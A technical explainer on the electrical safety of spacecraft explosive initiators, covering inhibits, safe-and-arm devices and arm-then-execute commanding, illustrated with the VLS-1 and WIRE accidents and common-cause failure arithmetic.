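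An initiator's no-fire level is the most current it can carry for a stated time without firing, and its all-fire level is the least current that reliably fires it. For an equivalent of the NSI, PacSci EMC's *Space Standard Initiator* lists a no-fire level of 1 amp and 1 watt for at least five minutes, and an all-fire level of 3.5 amps. The wire has a resistance R of about 1.05 ohms, and a current I heats it at a rate of I²R. One amp produces about 1 watt of heat, which can escape into the metal body before the powder gets hot enough to ignite. At 3.5 amps, the wire produces about 13 watts.

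PacSci EMC's *Hot Bridgewire Datasheet* (2018) defines the all-fire level as the current that fires an initiator with a probability of 0.999, and the no-fire level as the current that fires it with a probability of 0.001, each at 95% confidence. Proving the no-fire level directly would take about 3,000 initiators, but NASA's payload annex accepts the Bruceton test, which needs fewer. Engineers lower the current a step each time an initiator fires and raise it a step each time one does not. Most of the results fall near the current that fires half the initiators, and engineers calculate the no-fire level from their spread. That makes it partly an extrapolation, which is a good reason to keep stray currents well below it.

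Between 1 and 3.5 amps, a given initiator may or may not fire, so stray currents have to stay below this range and firing currents above it.

NASA's annex applies its design rules only to devices that could seriously injure someone or damage property if they fired by accident. Every device is assumed to be in this category unless tests show otherwise. To test whether a device is dangerous when held in the hand, engineers fire at least ten units and look for fragments, flame, high temperature or high pressure. A device that fails this test can still move to the less hazardous category once installed, if the structure around it contains the effects.

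### Static, radio and stray currents

A static discharge can fire an initiator without heating the bridgewire if it sparks through the powder from a pin to the metal case. The no-fire current does not measure this risk, so NASA's annex requires a separate test. The initiator must not fire when engineers discharge a capacitor charged to 25,000 volts, which roughly imitates a charged person, first between the pins and the case and then from one pin to the other. In the spacecraft, resistors of 10,000 to 100,000 ohms connect the firing wires to the structure. They drain charge before it can build up but pass far too little current to fire anything. Engineers have also tried to improve the initiator itself. *Development and verification of NASA Standard Initiator-2*, a report on one such project, lists protection from static "by means other than a spark gap" among the project's aims.

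Radio waves are harder to block with switches, because the wiring between an open switch and the initiator can act as an antenna. The annex does not accept a switch as protection against radio energy unless analysis and tests support it. *NASA Standard Initiator Susceptibility to UHF and S-Band Radio Frequency Power* found that radio energy could fire the NSI at lower levels than engineers had suspected. The testers fed the energy straight into the initiator to represent the worst case, so the result does not show that a nearby transmitter would fire an NSI in a well-shielded circuit. They also found that inert initiators, often made from fired ones, are poor substitutes for live ones in radio tests because firing changes their electrical properties.

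The main defence against radio energy is a metal shield around the firing wires. NASA's annex requires the shield to cover at least 85% of the cable's surface and leave no gaps at the connectors. The radio power that reaches an initiator must not exceed 1% of its no-fire power. Before anyone connects the initiator, a metal cap shields its pins. A plug that only shorts the pins together is not an acceptable substitute. Shielding also worked against simulated lightning. When the NSI testers drove lightning-like pulses along the shield of a realistic firing cable, no initiator fired and they detected no heating of the bridgewire.

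Stray current from the spacecraft's power supply can enter an explosive circuit through a damaged connector or a test meter. The annex therefore requires explosive circuits to have their own power source or supply line, and requires firing wires to be separate from control and monitoring wires. One bent connector pin must not be able to deliver more than a tenth of the no-fire current, a limit of 0.1 amp for the NSI. Test meters are limited to a tenth of the no-fire current or 0.05 amp, whichever is lower.

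These rules do not protect against a circuit built correctly from a faulty drawing. *Pyrotechnic Devices and Firing Circuits*, a NASA Office of Logic Design collection of papers and accident summaries, describes such a case involving ACTS, a satellite that a Space Shuttle carried into orbit. Firing the main explosive cord to release the satellite also set off the backup cord, which caused minor damage to the Shuttle. Engineers had tested the system from end to end, but they checked that it matched the erroneous design, not that it worked as intended.

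### Plugs and moving barriers

A safing plug is a connector that technicians insert by hand to break the firing circuit. It also shorts together the wires on the initiator's side, giving stray current an easier path than the bridgewire. Before launch, technicians replace it with an arming plug, which completes the circuit. The two plugs must differ in colour, shape and name. NASA's annex places the safing plug after the electronic switches and as close to the explosive as possible, on the principle that the most reliable break should come last. If the plug came earlier, energy could enter the wiring between it and the explosive.

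Wherever the plug is placed, some wire remains between it and the initiator. The annex therefore requires a safe-and-arm device for solid rocket motor ignition systems, and for other systems that could kill several people, if they use low-voltage initiators like the NSI. The initiator in a rocket motor sets off a second charge, which may set off a third, in a sequence called the explosive train that lights the motor. In the safe position, a safe-and-arm device puts a solid barrier between the initiator and the next charge. If the initiator goes off by accident, the barrier contains the explosion and the motor does not light. The device also disconnects both firing wires, shorts the bridgewire and grounds it through a resistor.

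In a common design the barrier is a rotor that turns 90 degrees between safe and armed, and an electrical signal can turn it from a distance. The annex sets rules for how the barrier and its position display behave in between:

| Rotation from safe | If the initiator fires | What the display may show |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10° | The barrier stops the explosion | "Safe" |
| 10° to 50° | The barrier stops the explosion | Neither "safe" nor "armed" |
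| 50° to just short of armed | The explosion may get through | Neither "safe" nor "armed" |
| 90° | The explosion gets through | "Armed" |

People must treat the device as armed whenever the display does not show "safe". The barrier must work until it has rotated 50 degrees from the safe position, but the display may show "safe" only within the first 10 degrees, so a slightly inaccurate display would not put anyone in danger. The device itself and a remote indicator must both show the position.

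A technician can move the device to its safe position by hand but cannot arm it that way. Inserting and turning a safing pin, which has a red streamer, forces the barrier to safe and holds it there even if someone sends an arming signal. The pin will not come out while the arming circuit has power, and removing it at other times does not arm the device. The barrier must reach either position within one second of a signal, and the device must not go off when dropped 20 feet (6 metres) onto a steel plate.

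### Inhibit, Arm, Enable and Fire

Spacecraft without a mechanical barrier depend on the electrical steps before the initiator. JPL uses four independent functions in series, called Inhibit, Arm, Enable and Fire, and current can flow only when all four permit it.

Arming is second on the list but happens first, when ground staff arm the circuit at the launch pad. The Inhibit protects people throughout ground operations, even after arming, and usually ends when the spacecraft separates from the rocket. After that, only Enable and Fire remain. The spacecraft issues the Enable shortly before the event, often for a whole group of devices, and Fire then sends current to a particular initiator. In flight, JPL's Enable therefore serves as the "arm" step of a two-step command.

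Devices can share an Enable only if the order in which they fire doesn't matter. Suppose a solar panel has four release bolts that can fire in any order. If one of the Fire switches has failed closed, its bolt fires as soon as the group is enabled, slightly before the others, and the panel still opens. But a Mars lander has to open its parachute before it drops its heat shield. If both shared an Enable and the heat shield's Fire switch had failed closed, enabling the parachute would also release the heat shield. With separate Enables, the heat shield would stay attached until its own Enable, shortly before the planned release time.

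A second circuit protects against the opposite failure, a switch that will not close. JPL puts two NSIs in each device, each with its own firing circuit. Separating a stage or a heat shield commonly takes three devices at once, so the power supply must be able to fire six NSIs together. JPL typically limits the current to 5 to 7 amps per NSI, for a total of 30 to 42 amps.

The lower end of that range leaves a margin above the all-fire level. The upper limit protects the rest of the circuit, because a battery can push a very large current through a short circuit and destroy the switches and wiring. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, a contractor running ground tests on one Goddard spacecraft fired the explosive devices successfully but damaged a component in the firing circuit, leaving the circuit unable to deliver enough energy for the mission. JPL advises designing the parts for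 at least four full firings: two tests, the flight and one in reserve.

After an initiator fires, it may cause a short circuit by leaving a path of almost no resistance between the live wire and the metal case. Lien Yang studied this effect in 1999 after it occurred in two launch vehicles. Current kept flowing for the whole firing command, which lasted between 45 milliseconds and 2 seconds, long after the initiator had fired. JPL typically uses pulses of only 10 to 20 milliseconds. The pulse has to last long enough for the relay to close, which may take several milliseconds, and for the initiator to fire. A longer pulse only adds to the risk of damage.

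### Two rocket motors that lit on the ground

On 14 April 1964, workers at Cape Kennedy in Florida were preparing the solid-fuel third stage of a Delta rocket for launch with a solar observatory satellite. Cummings reported the next day, in *Rocket Explodes at Cape Kennedy, Was Part of Harvard-Led Project*, that they had just joined the motor to the satellite when the motor ignited indoors and injured eleven people. Three later died. The Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *Memorial to Cape Industrial Fatalities* names two of them as Sidney Dagel, a missile technician, and John Fassett, who coordinated spacecraft work for NASA Goddard.

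According to *OSO 2* (1991), a short blog history of the satellite, the motor flew up to the ceiling. The post attributes the accident to an igniter that, unlike the one on a later version of the motor, was sensitive to static from normal activity in the clean room. If that is right, static could fire the motor without anyone sending a wrong command or closing a wrong switch. The explanation is plausible, but an unofficial history is weaker evidence than an accident investigation.

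An accident in Brazil on 22 August 2003 is much better documented. The country's VLS-1 satellite launcher was standing in its assembly tower at Alcântara when one of its four first-stage motors ignited, and the fire killed 21 people. The official investigation, Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório da Investigação do Acidente Ocorrido com o VLS-1 V03* (2004), found that the motor had burned normally for about 40 seconds. That morning, technicians had installed detonators in all four motors and connected two of them to the firing line, including the one that ignited about two hours later.

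The electrical barriers were in place. The firing panel was set to safe, and the responsible person had its key. The firing line was disconnected, shorted and grounded in the control bunker. Closer to the rocket, safety relays also separated the line from the detonators and, in their resting position, shorted the detonator wires together.

Investigators tested whether a stray current could still have fired the motor. They passed 1 amp, the no-fire level, through an explosive component from the same batch for two hours and three minutes. The component heated to above 60°C but did not go off until they raised the current to 1.44 amps. They also soaked a connector in salt water, in case rain had got in, and measured less than 0.4 amps between its pins. They concluded that a stray current was unlikely.

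The investigators thought a static discharge was more likely. The firing wires had no shielding inside the first stage, where they ran close to other wires. In the laboratory, a discharge into a wire wound loosely around a simulated detonator's leads fired the detonator. When two simulated detonators shared a circuit, only one went off, which matched the recovered wreckage. Static is usually a minor concern in a humid tropical climate, but technicians were blowing cold, dry air under a plastic cover over the top of the rocket.

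The static explanation is also consistent with the relays being set to safe. Shorting two wires together prevents a voltage between them, which keeps current out of the bridgewire. But both wires can still pick up the same charge, which can then jump from a pin to the case. Resistors in the relay box connected the wires to the grounded line, but the investigators judged that the wires were still effectively isolated. They did not prove that static was the cause, and they examined its possible origins less thoroughly than those of a stray current. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that they did not identify an "active fault", such as an error or a rule violation.

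The investigators were more definite that a mechanical barrier after the detonators, which the VLS-1 lacked, could have prevented the accident. NASA's annex requires such a barrier for solid motors with this type of initiator. The VLS-1 case is a strong argument for the rule, because a barrier works wherever the energy comes from, so the designers would not have had to foresee the plastic cover or the dry air.

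The number of deaths also depended on how many people were nearby. NASA's annex calls for designs that, where possible, let technicians install initiators just before the final electrical connection on the launch pad. At Alcântara, teams were still adjusting a camera, fitting cable covers and pressurising the nozzle controls after the detonators were in place. Flight International reported that some technicians did not know about the igniters. It said the igniters were installed the day before the accident, but the official report says they were installed on the morning of the accident.

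### A jetpack that did not start

An initiator that is hard to fire by accident can also fail to fire when needed. SAFER is a small jetpack that lets an astronaut who has come loose during a spacewalk fly back to the spacecraft. On 1 October 1997, during a Space Shuttle mission, the NSI in one of these packs received its firing pulse but did not fire. The valve it was supposed to open stayed shut, so no nitrogen reached the thrusters.

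NASA Office of Logic Design's *STS-86 USA Simplified Aid for EVA Rescue (SAFER) Failure* (2004) describes a circuit that could not reliably fire its initiator. The circuit applied a constant voltage of about 4.5 volts across the initiator, whose resistance was 1.09 ohms before installation. Designers had chosen that voltage to drive 4.1 amps, comfortably above the all-fire level. But the pulse heated the bridgewire and raised its resistance to about 1.6 ohms. The same voltage could then drive only 2.8 amps, which gave the initiator about a 60% chance of firing.

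Checking the initiator before the flight would not have revealed the problem, because 1.09 ohms is within the normal range. Adding a second initiator on an identical circuit would have given only an 84% chance that at least one worked, assuming the two fired independently. The better remedy is a circuit that keeps the current at 4.1 amps as the wire heats up.

The Apollo programme had a similar problem while qualifying the motor that pulls the escape tower away from the capsule. Each bridgewire should have received 5 amps, but NASA Office of Logic Design records that engineers used the wrong wiring harness, which supplied only about 2.5. A successful firing would not have ruled out this kind of fault, because a circuit with a 60% chance of working will pass five live tests in a row about once in 13 attempts. Measuring the current throughout the pulse can expose the shortfall in a single test,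 even if the initiator fires.

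## When do several barriers amount to only one?

Three inhibits protect against two failures only if no single event can remove all three. In March 1999, NASA lost the main mission of its Wide-Field Infrared Explorer (WIRE) to such an event. Operators switched on the electronics box that controlled the satellite's explosive devices, and the devices fired before the command to arm them arrived.

### A telescope cooled by frozen hydrogen

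WIRE carried a 30-centimetre telescope for studying distant galaxies in infrared light. A warm telescope gives off infrared itself, so engineers put this one inside a cryostat, a kind of vacuum flask cooled by frozen hydrogen. In orbit, the hydrogen would absorb heat, slowly turn to gas and escape through a vent. *Recovery of the Wide-Field Infrared Explorer Spacecraft* (Everett, Correll and colleagues) describes two tanks, one inside the other. The outer tank kept the telescope below 12 kelvin (about −261°C) and shielded the inner tank, which kept the detectors below 7 kelvin.

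Both tanks stayed sealed during launch. The hydrogen would begin to melt about eight hours after the ground crew disconnected the liquid helium that kept it cold, so operators wanted to open the outer tank's vent as early as possible. An explosive device opened the vent. Others were to eject the telescope's cover later, which until then kept out heat from the Sun and the Earth. A single unit, the pyro box, fired all of these devices.

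About half an hour after launch, WIRE came within range of a ground station in Antarctica, which sent the commands to open the vent about a second apart. The main events come from the timeline in NASA's *WIRE Mishap Investigation Board Report* (1999):

| Seconds after 03:27 UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 45.0 | The ground sends the command to turn on the pyro box's first power line |
| 45.6 | Telemetry shows the box still off |
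| 46.0 | The ground sends the command for the second power line |
| 47.0 | The ground sends the arm command |
| 47.2 | Telemetry shows the first power line on |
| **47.5** | **The satellite's rate of turn rises sharply** |
| 48.0 | The ground sends the command to fire the vent device |
| 49.0 | The satellite registers the arm command |
| 49.2 | Current rises as the arming relay operates |
| 49.6 | The satellite registers the vent command |

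The satellite registered the arm command 1.5 seconds after the turn rate rose, and the vent command 0.6 seconds after that. The arming relay's current, measured separately, confirms this order. A log of sent commands alone might suggest that arming was to blame, because the ground sent the arm command half a second before the rise. At 47.5 seconds, the only change to the pyro box was that its power had come on.

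The extra rotation probably came from gas leaving the vent. NASA's board calculated that ejecting the cover would have added only a few tenths of a degree per second, and it found no distinct sign of the ejection in the motion data. Other evidence suggested that the cover had come off. Ground tracking found three objects in orbit, one about the size and mass of the cover, and the cryostat was warming as the board would expect with the telescope open.

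Opening the vent two seconds early did no harm, but losing the cover exposed the cryostat to 100 times its design heat load. The outer tank should have lasted 120 days but was empty in under 12 hours. The escaping gas spun the satellite up to 60 revolutions per minute. According to Barrowman's *WIRE Case Study*, the vent had a T-shaped end to balance the thrust, but a nearby structure deflected the stronger flow. An engineer had noticed this risk before launch, and the project office left the vent alone because it expected only a gentle flow, so the vent's balance also depended on the cover staying on.

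Operators saw the satellite start to turn and attributed the motion to the planned opening of the vent. Everett and colleagues recall that it took a month for detailed analysis to show that the motion had begun too early. By then the team had stopped the spin. Astronomers later used the satellite's star tracker to study oscillations in stars.

### One chip behind both steps

The cover nominally had three barriers. One relay connected the battery to the pyro box, a second armed the firing circuit, and transistors released the current. But a single field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections engineers set after manufacture, controlled both the arming relay and the transistors. Closing the first relay removed the first barrier and also started the FPGA, which could not reliably maintain the other two barriers during startup.

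One fault was in the reset. The chip stored its state in flip-flops, small circuits that each hold a 1 or a 0, and a flip-flop can come up as either at power-on. A reset signal should have set them to safe values. The designers made this reset synchronous, so it acted only on a clock tick, but the crystal oscillator that supplied the ticks took time to start. Until the first tick, the flip-flops kept their power-on values. Katz, a NASA Goddard engineer who had analysed the failure for the board, calculated in *Programmable Logic Application Notes* (1999) that if those values were random, the circuit would fail catastrophically one time in four.

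The other fault would have mattered even with a perfect reset. Katz, Barto and Erickson explain in *Logic Design Pathology and Space Flight Electronics* that this type of chip contains isolating transistors, which protect it from the high voltage used to program it. In normal use, an internal circuit called a charge pump keeps these transistors on so that signals can pass. Until the pump has started, the chip's outputs may not follow its logic. On WIRE, those outputs ran directly to the circuits that drove the arming relay and the firing transistors, with nothing to block a false signal.

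When Katz powered up a spare WIRE chip after 24 hours without power, its ARM and FIRE outputs came on together. An immediate repeat produced no false signal.

The board concluded that either fault could have fired the devices, alone or in combination with the other. Space Daily's *Design Errors Caused WIRE Failure* quotes the board's chairman, Darrell Branscome: "The system operated the way it was designed. Unfortunately, the design was flawed." Because neither fault required a broken part, a design that can survive any two component failures is no safer against this kind of accident.

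### How the fault got through testing

Engineers at the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah, which built the instrument, tested the box with live explosive devices. They powered it from a laboratory supply whose voltage took 150 to 200 milliseconds to rise, whereas in flight a relay applied the battery's voltage almost at once. The slow rise hid a false signal that lasted about 2 milliseconds. Later tests on an engineering model showed that the same supply would have exposed the fault if a relay had connected it to the box.

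On the assembled satellite, engineers replaced the explosive devices with a test box. Barrowman writes that its designers had concentrated on checking that each device received current when it should fire, and gave little thought to current that arrived when it should not. The test box also did not behave like a real device for the first 21 milliseconds. It still once registered a firing as the pyro box powered up. Fafaul and Ellis explain that the team dismissed this valid warning partly because the test box was known for false triggers. The signal did not reappear when engineers immediately repeated the test.

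The repeat was misleading because the chip's behaviour depended on how long it had been off. Engineers were powering up the system almost every day, which left some charge in the chip, so it kept starting safely. Before launch, the box was off for about two weeks, and its next start was in orbit with live explosives attached.

*Lessons Learned, A Project Manager's Perspective* (Fafaul, 2011) reproduces slides from a January 1999 readiness review. The slides list about 1,500 hours of trouble-free testing for all the satellite's electronics and no open anomalies. But one table gives 1,484 hours for the main power electronics and only 125 for the pyro box, five of them since the previous July. The box needed to be tested with more starts after a long time without power, and more hours alone would not have helped.

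Jim Watzin, the project manager, doubted that even a full end-to-end test would have caught such a subtle defect. The board was more confident that one would have. The two views are compatible, because revealing the defect required a fast-rising supply, a box that had been off for a long time and equipment that could detect a brief unwanted current, and an otherwise realistic test could easily have lacked one of these. Katz and colleagues conclude that engineers have to analyse such a design and cannot qualify it by testing alone.

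That analysis never took place. NASA's board judged that reviewers who knew firing circuits would have found the fault, but the pyro box was unfinished when the project held its design review. The team then lost track of the make-up review it still needed when the instrument's manager changed. Responsibility was also split, with Goddard running the mission, JPL managing the instrument and the Utah laboratory building it. An informal motto, "insight, not oversight", discouraged the three organisations from checking one another's work. The manufacturer described the chip's start-up behaviour in its application notes but not on the data sheet.

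Ejecting the cover on WIRE was both a must-work and a must-not-work function. Bryan Fafaul, the mission manager, recalled that the team spent three years making sure the cover would come off and probably only a few hours making sure it would stay on.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) define a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components fail at the same time through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes them all to that cause. On WIRE, the cause was the chip's uncontrolled start, and the coupling was the wiring from that chip to both the relay and the transistors. Designers could have addressed the cause by improving the reset, or the coupling by adding a switch that the chip did not control.

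The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each barrier fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that defeats every barrier at once. The shared cause then has a probability of βp, and each barrier fails on its own with a probability of (1 − β)p. For three barriers, the chance of losing all of them is approximately:

βp + [(1 − β)p]³

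If p is 1 in 1,000, the figure used earlier for propellant valves, and β is 1%, the first term is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The second is only about 1 in a billion. The barriers are therefore about 10,000 times more likely to all fail than if they were independent, even though 99% of each barrier's failures are unrelated to the others.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two barriers | Three barriers | Four barriers |
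|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 100 in a million | 100 in a million |

At 1%, a third barrier barely reduces the risk and a fourth makes no visible difference, but halving β halves the risk. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can bring the total below the probability of the common cause.

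Choosing β is difficult. Analysts can take generic values from nuclear plant records, but Stott, Britton and colleagues caution in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that the models behind those values assume that the plants test equipment in particular ways. Spacecraft engineers may test differently, and they cannot test a one-shot device without using it up.

An average is also a poor guide to a design error that appears only in certain conditions. An analyst who gave WIRE's arming and firing circuits a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 each, and a pessimistic β of 10%, would have calculated a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Katz's figure was 1 in 4 for a start with the flip-flops in random states. Analysts can use the beta-factor model to explain why extra barriers stop helping, but not to show that a particular set of barriers is independent.

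### Looking for the shared cause

A more direct approach is to search the design for one event that removes two barriers. Five kinds of separation are worth checking:

| What to separate | Practical test | On WIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Turn each supply on, off and down to a low voltage, and see which barriers change | The same supply started the chip and fed the firing circuit |
| Logic | Assume that every output of a chip or program takes its worst value at once | One chip produced both ARM and FIRE |
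| Command source | Look for a message, script or person that can remove several barriers | One ground sequence sent the power, arm and fire commands |
| Timing | Look for moments when several barriers are out of control together | Neither ARM nor FIRE was under control at power-on |
| Designer | Look for one assumption, drawing or team behind several barriers | Both steps were in one box, which no outside expert had reviewed |

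The devices fired before the arm command arrived, so the ground sequence did not cause the loss. But the commands were a second apart, so nobody could have checked the effect of one before the next was sent. Two steps from one source are weaker protection than they appear, even when each operates a separate switch.

Using two of the same part creates a shared cause of failure as well. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves with similar designs, manufacture, use and surroundings, which are more likely to fail together than expected from their individual failure rates. Two different designs would share fewer weaknesses, but engineers would have to understand and test both.

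Barriers cannot be completely separate, since they all fly on the same spacecraft and often depend on the same battery. A shared part is much less worrying if its failure leaves the barriers in place. For example, a relay that springs open when it loses power still blocks the firing circuit if the battery dies. WIRE's chip was dangerous because its uncontrolled state could remove both barriers.

### Rules for the moment of power-on

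JPL's current rules require each subsystem to enter a single, unambiguous safe state whenever power comes on or returns after a drop in voltage. Reset circuits must keep control from the moment power comes on until the electronics are ready, and at shutdown until the voltage is too low to cause a false output. Designers must also apply resets asynchronously, without waiting for the clock, and release them synchronously. A reset like this would have removed WIRE's dependence on the oscillator.

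It would not have been enough, because the chip's logic might not control its outputs until the charge pump started. Katz therefore recommends adding a power-on reset circuit and separate logic after the chip to block its outputs, to keep critical signals under control during startup.

NASA's board recommended considering a simpler protection, a separate inhibit that takes its own command to remove. An operator could turn on the pyro box with the inhibit in place, and a false signal would not send current to the explosives. This protection is stronger because it works even if nobody has foreseen why the chip might produce a false signal. It also fits JPL's practice of keeping the stages of a firing circuit independent.

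JPL requires telemetry to identify every power-on reset, and requires the state of hardware inhibits to be visible whether or not the spacecraft has power. But telemetry can easily miss a 2-millisecond pulse, and WIRE reported the voltage on its vent circuit only once every five seconds. The board therefore recommended testing how electronics behave as they turn on, particularly if they control irreversible events. For a chip like WIRE's, those tests have to include starts after a long time without power and starts with supply voltages that rise at different speeds, because Katz found that both could change the result.

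## How does arm-then-execute commanding work?

The WIRE board recommended giving an inhibit its own command, and arm-then-execute commanding is the usual way to do this. The execute command works only for a short time after the arm command, so the order and timing of the messages matter as well as their content.

Engineers describe the arrangement as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Take an engine burn as the protected function. The system starts in the safe state, with every inhibit in place. An arm command removes one inhibit and starts a timer. If an execute command arrives before the timer runs out, the engine fires. When the burn ends, the system restores its inhibits and returns to safe, so another burn needs another arm command. A cautious design might respond to events like this:

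| Event | If safe | If armed | If executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm command | Arm and start the timer | Acknowledge, but let the timer run on | Reject |
| Execute command | Reject and report | Start the action | Reject |
| Disarm command | Stay safe | Return to safe | Stop the action, if anything can stop it |
| Timer runs out | Does not apply | Return to safe | Does not apply |
| Computer restarts | Stay safe | Return to safe | Depends on the function |

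An execute command that arrives too early or too late fails because the system is not armed, and the sender has to start again with the arm command. NASA's *SWE-134*, a page of the agency's software handbook, requires software to reject any out-of-sequence command that could cause a hazard, and to start up in a known safe state. ECSS (2025) requires the spacecraft to notify the ground whenever it fails to accept or carry out a ground command. Without that report, operators might think a late command failed because the firing circuit was broken.

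Repeated commands are common, because an operator who receives no acknowledgement may send the same one again. ECSS does not allow repetition to cause any permanent loss of function. A second execute command is harmless if the first has already cut a bolt, but it could start a second engine burn if the system stayed armed. If each arm command restarted the timer, a faulty script that sent one every few seconds could keep the system armed indefinitely. ECSS also rules out commands that switch a device on and off alternately. An arm command of that kind would disarm the system on its second arrival and arm it again on the third.

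### Giving the armed state a physical meaning

If "armed" is only a value in the computer's memory, a single memory fault can have the same effect as the arm command. NASA's *Including Key Design Features in Safety-Critical Pyrotechnic Firing Circuits* (2023) therefore recommends that arming apply power to the firing circuit, and only when firing is imminent. Some recent programmes had instead put the arm function in software, or in ground equipment to protect the launch crew, so the last switches before the explosive always had power. When power is applied in stages, an unexpected voltage in the firing circuit also warns that a firing may follow.

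Circuits that store a fire signal can defeat this protection. NASA's *Latching Safety Critical Signals in Pyrotechnic Circuits* (2023) describes a circuit that stored a "yes" whenever a pulse reached its fire input, even one lasting a few nanoseconds. One such circuit accidentally fired a device during a shock test, and NASA judged its sensitivity to noise to be a contributing cause. For two-step systems, the paper suggests having the fire pulse store the state of the arm line at that instant, so that noise on the fire line stores a "yes" only while the arm signal is present. Another remedy is a filter that blocks any signal shorter than, for example, 100 milliseconds.

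Noise can still fire an armed circuit under the first remedy, and a long enough disturbance still gets through the second. Both work better if the system spends little time armed.

### What the second command is worth

JPL requires at least two independent commands or actions to start a hazardous event on the ground or a mission-critical event in flight. ECSS requires at least two separate command actions for a mission-critical function, such as firing an explosive device, so one telecommand that arrives at the wrong time cannot start the function. For the same reason, NASA prohibits a single software event or action from initiating a hazard.

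A second command adds little protection against noise on the radio link. Suppose a spacecraft receives 1,000 frames a day for ten years, or 3.65 million in all. At JPL's limit of one undetected error in a billion frames, the chance that at least one bad frame gets through is about 1 in 270. If that frame contains a random 16-bit command code, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the code for execute. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 18 million even without a second command.

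The choice of codes matters because errors can also arise on board, after the link's checks. Suppose each bit of a command waiting in memory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of flipping. If the codes for arm and execute differ by one bit, a repeated arm command has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming an execute command, and it would arrive when the system was already armed. If the codes differ by four bits, all four must flip, and the chance of that is 1 in 100 billion billion if the flips are independent.

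The larger benefit is against mistakes by people and programs, which arrive as valid messages. Imagine a badly run mission that sends ten stray arm commands and ten stray execute commands a year, at random and unrelated times. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so with a window of w seconds, the expected number of accidental actions per year is roughly:

10 × 10 × w / 31.5 million

| Design | Average rate of accidental actions |
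|---|---|
| One command | 10 a year |
| Two commands, no timeout | 5 a year |
| Two commands, 24-hour window | One in 4 years |
| Two commands, 10-minute window | One in 500 years |
| Two commands, 5-second window | One in 60,000 years |

Most of the protection in arm-then-execute commanding comes from the timeout. Without it, requiring a second command only halves the rate of accidental executions, because a stray arm command leaves the system armed until the next stray execute command.

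These figures assume that the stray commands are independent. If one stray arm command in a hundred comes from someone running the wrong procedure, which then sends the execute command two seconds later, that alone causes an accidental action once every ten years on average. Shortening the window from ten minutes to five seconds doesn't change that rate.

### Two commands from one script

Read literally, the European (ECSS) rules would allow one script to send both the arm and execute commands. ECSS requires each telecommand to perform a single function, but it counts starting a stored schedule as one function, however many commands the schedule contains. One telecommand could therefore start a schedule containing the two separate command actions that the rules require. Each command packet must also identify its source, but ECSS treats commands from a stored schedule as coming from the ground,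 so the label would not show whether a person had just decided to send them.

JPL's word "independent" means more than "separate", and the ban in *SWE-134* is the clearest of the three because it covers the event that starts the script. Two commands can be independent with respect to one cause of accidental execution but not another. Putting both commands in one script still protects against a corrupted message or a single faulty switch, since neither can supply both commands, but not against someone running the script on the wrong day.

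Brown, Merritt and Dell'Osso (1988) explain in *Commanding 1102*, a training workbook for flight controllers, that the Space Shuttle's computer first stored a two-stage command in a buffer and sent a copy back to Mission Control. In automatic mode, a ground computer compared the copy with the original bit by bit and, if they matched, sent a second command to execute it. This check could detect transmission errors, but if a controller had chosen the wrong command, the copy would still have matched and the controller would have had no chance to reconsider.

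In manual mode, the controller compared both versions on a screen, where asterisks marked any differences, and then sent the execute command. This gave the controller time to notice a wrong choice, but Brown and colleagues warn that the ground computer did not stop a controller from executing a command that the Shuttle had stored incorrectly. It would be better to combine the two modes, so that the computer blocks any mismatch and a person decides whether to execute a match. The ECSS rule for loading mission-critical values into a hardware register would allow this, because it requires a separate execute command so that operators can verify the data first.

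NASA recommends that the two actions an operator at a console takes to override software use different input mechanisms, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or different windows or modes. Scripts can apply the same idea by preparing the spacecraft, sending the arm command, and then stopping. An operator sends the execute command from another window after seeing telemetry that confirms the armed state. The pause has to be long enough for that telemetry to arrive, and the one-second gaps between WIRE's commands were too short.

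### How long to stay armed

The arming window has to be long enough for the intended execute command to arrive but short enough to keep out a mistaken one. Suppose a satellite in low orbit takes two seconds to report that it has armed a function, the operator needs five seconds to read the report and respond, and the execute command takes one second to get through the ground system. Radio delay adds only a few milliseconds, so the normal case takes about eight seconds. Resending a lost command might add five more, so 15 seconds is a reasonable window.

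A much shorter window would make the system reject valid commands, and operators might respond by scripting both steps, which removes the pause for confirmation. A much longer window could outlast the satellite's pass over the ground station, typically about ten minutes, and leave the satellite armed where nobody can send a disarm command. The timer should also keep running if the flight software stops. A software timer may freeze too, but a hardware timer that cuts power to the arming circuit keeps running.

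An arming window of a few seconds is too short for an operator on Earth who waits for confirmation from a spacecraft at Mars. With the signal delay at Perseverance's landing, the execute command would arrive at least 22 minutes after the spacecraft armed. A 25-minute window would allow for that delay, but it would keep the function armed 300 times as long as the five-second window that NASA's guide gives for a capsule's parachutes. Sending both commands together would avoid the wait, but the operator could not check the first before the second took effect.

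Distant spacecraft usually carry both commands in a stored sequence, with the arm command just before the execute command. The onboard clock can separate them by a second or two, and if the sequence stops between them, a timer returns the system to its safe state. The drawback, as with any script, is that a single sequence supplies both steps. Reviewers on the ground can partly compensate by checking the sequence before uplink, and the spacecraft can check its own state when the commands are due.

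### Three signals for the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle used a three-step version for its explosive devices. Each device had a firing controller that released energy only when the arm, fire 1 and fire 2 signals were all present. *SRB Ignition*, a NASA description of the launch sequence, explains that the arm signal charged a capacitor in the controller to 40 volts. The fire signals then released the charge.

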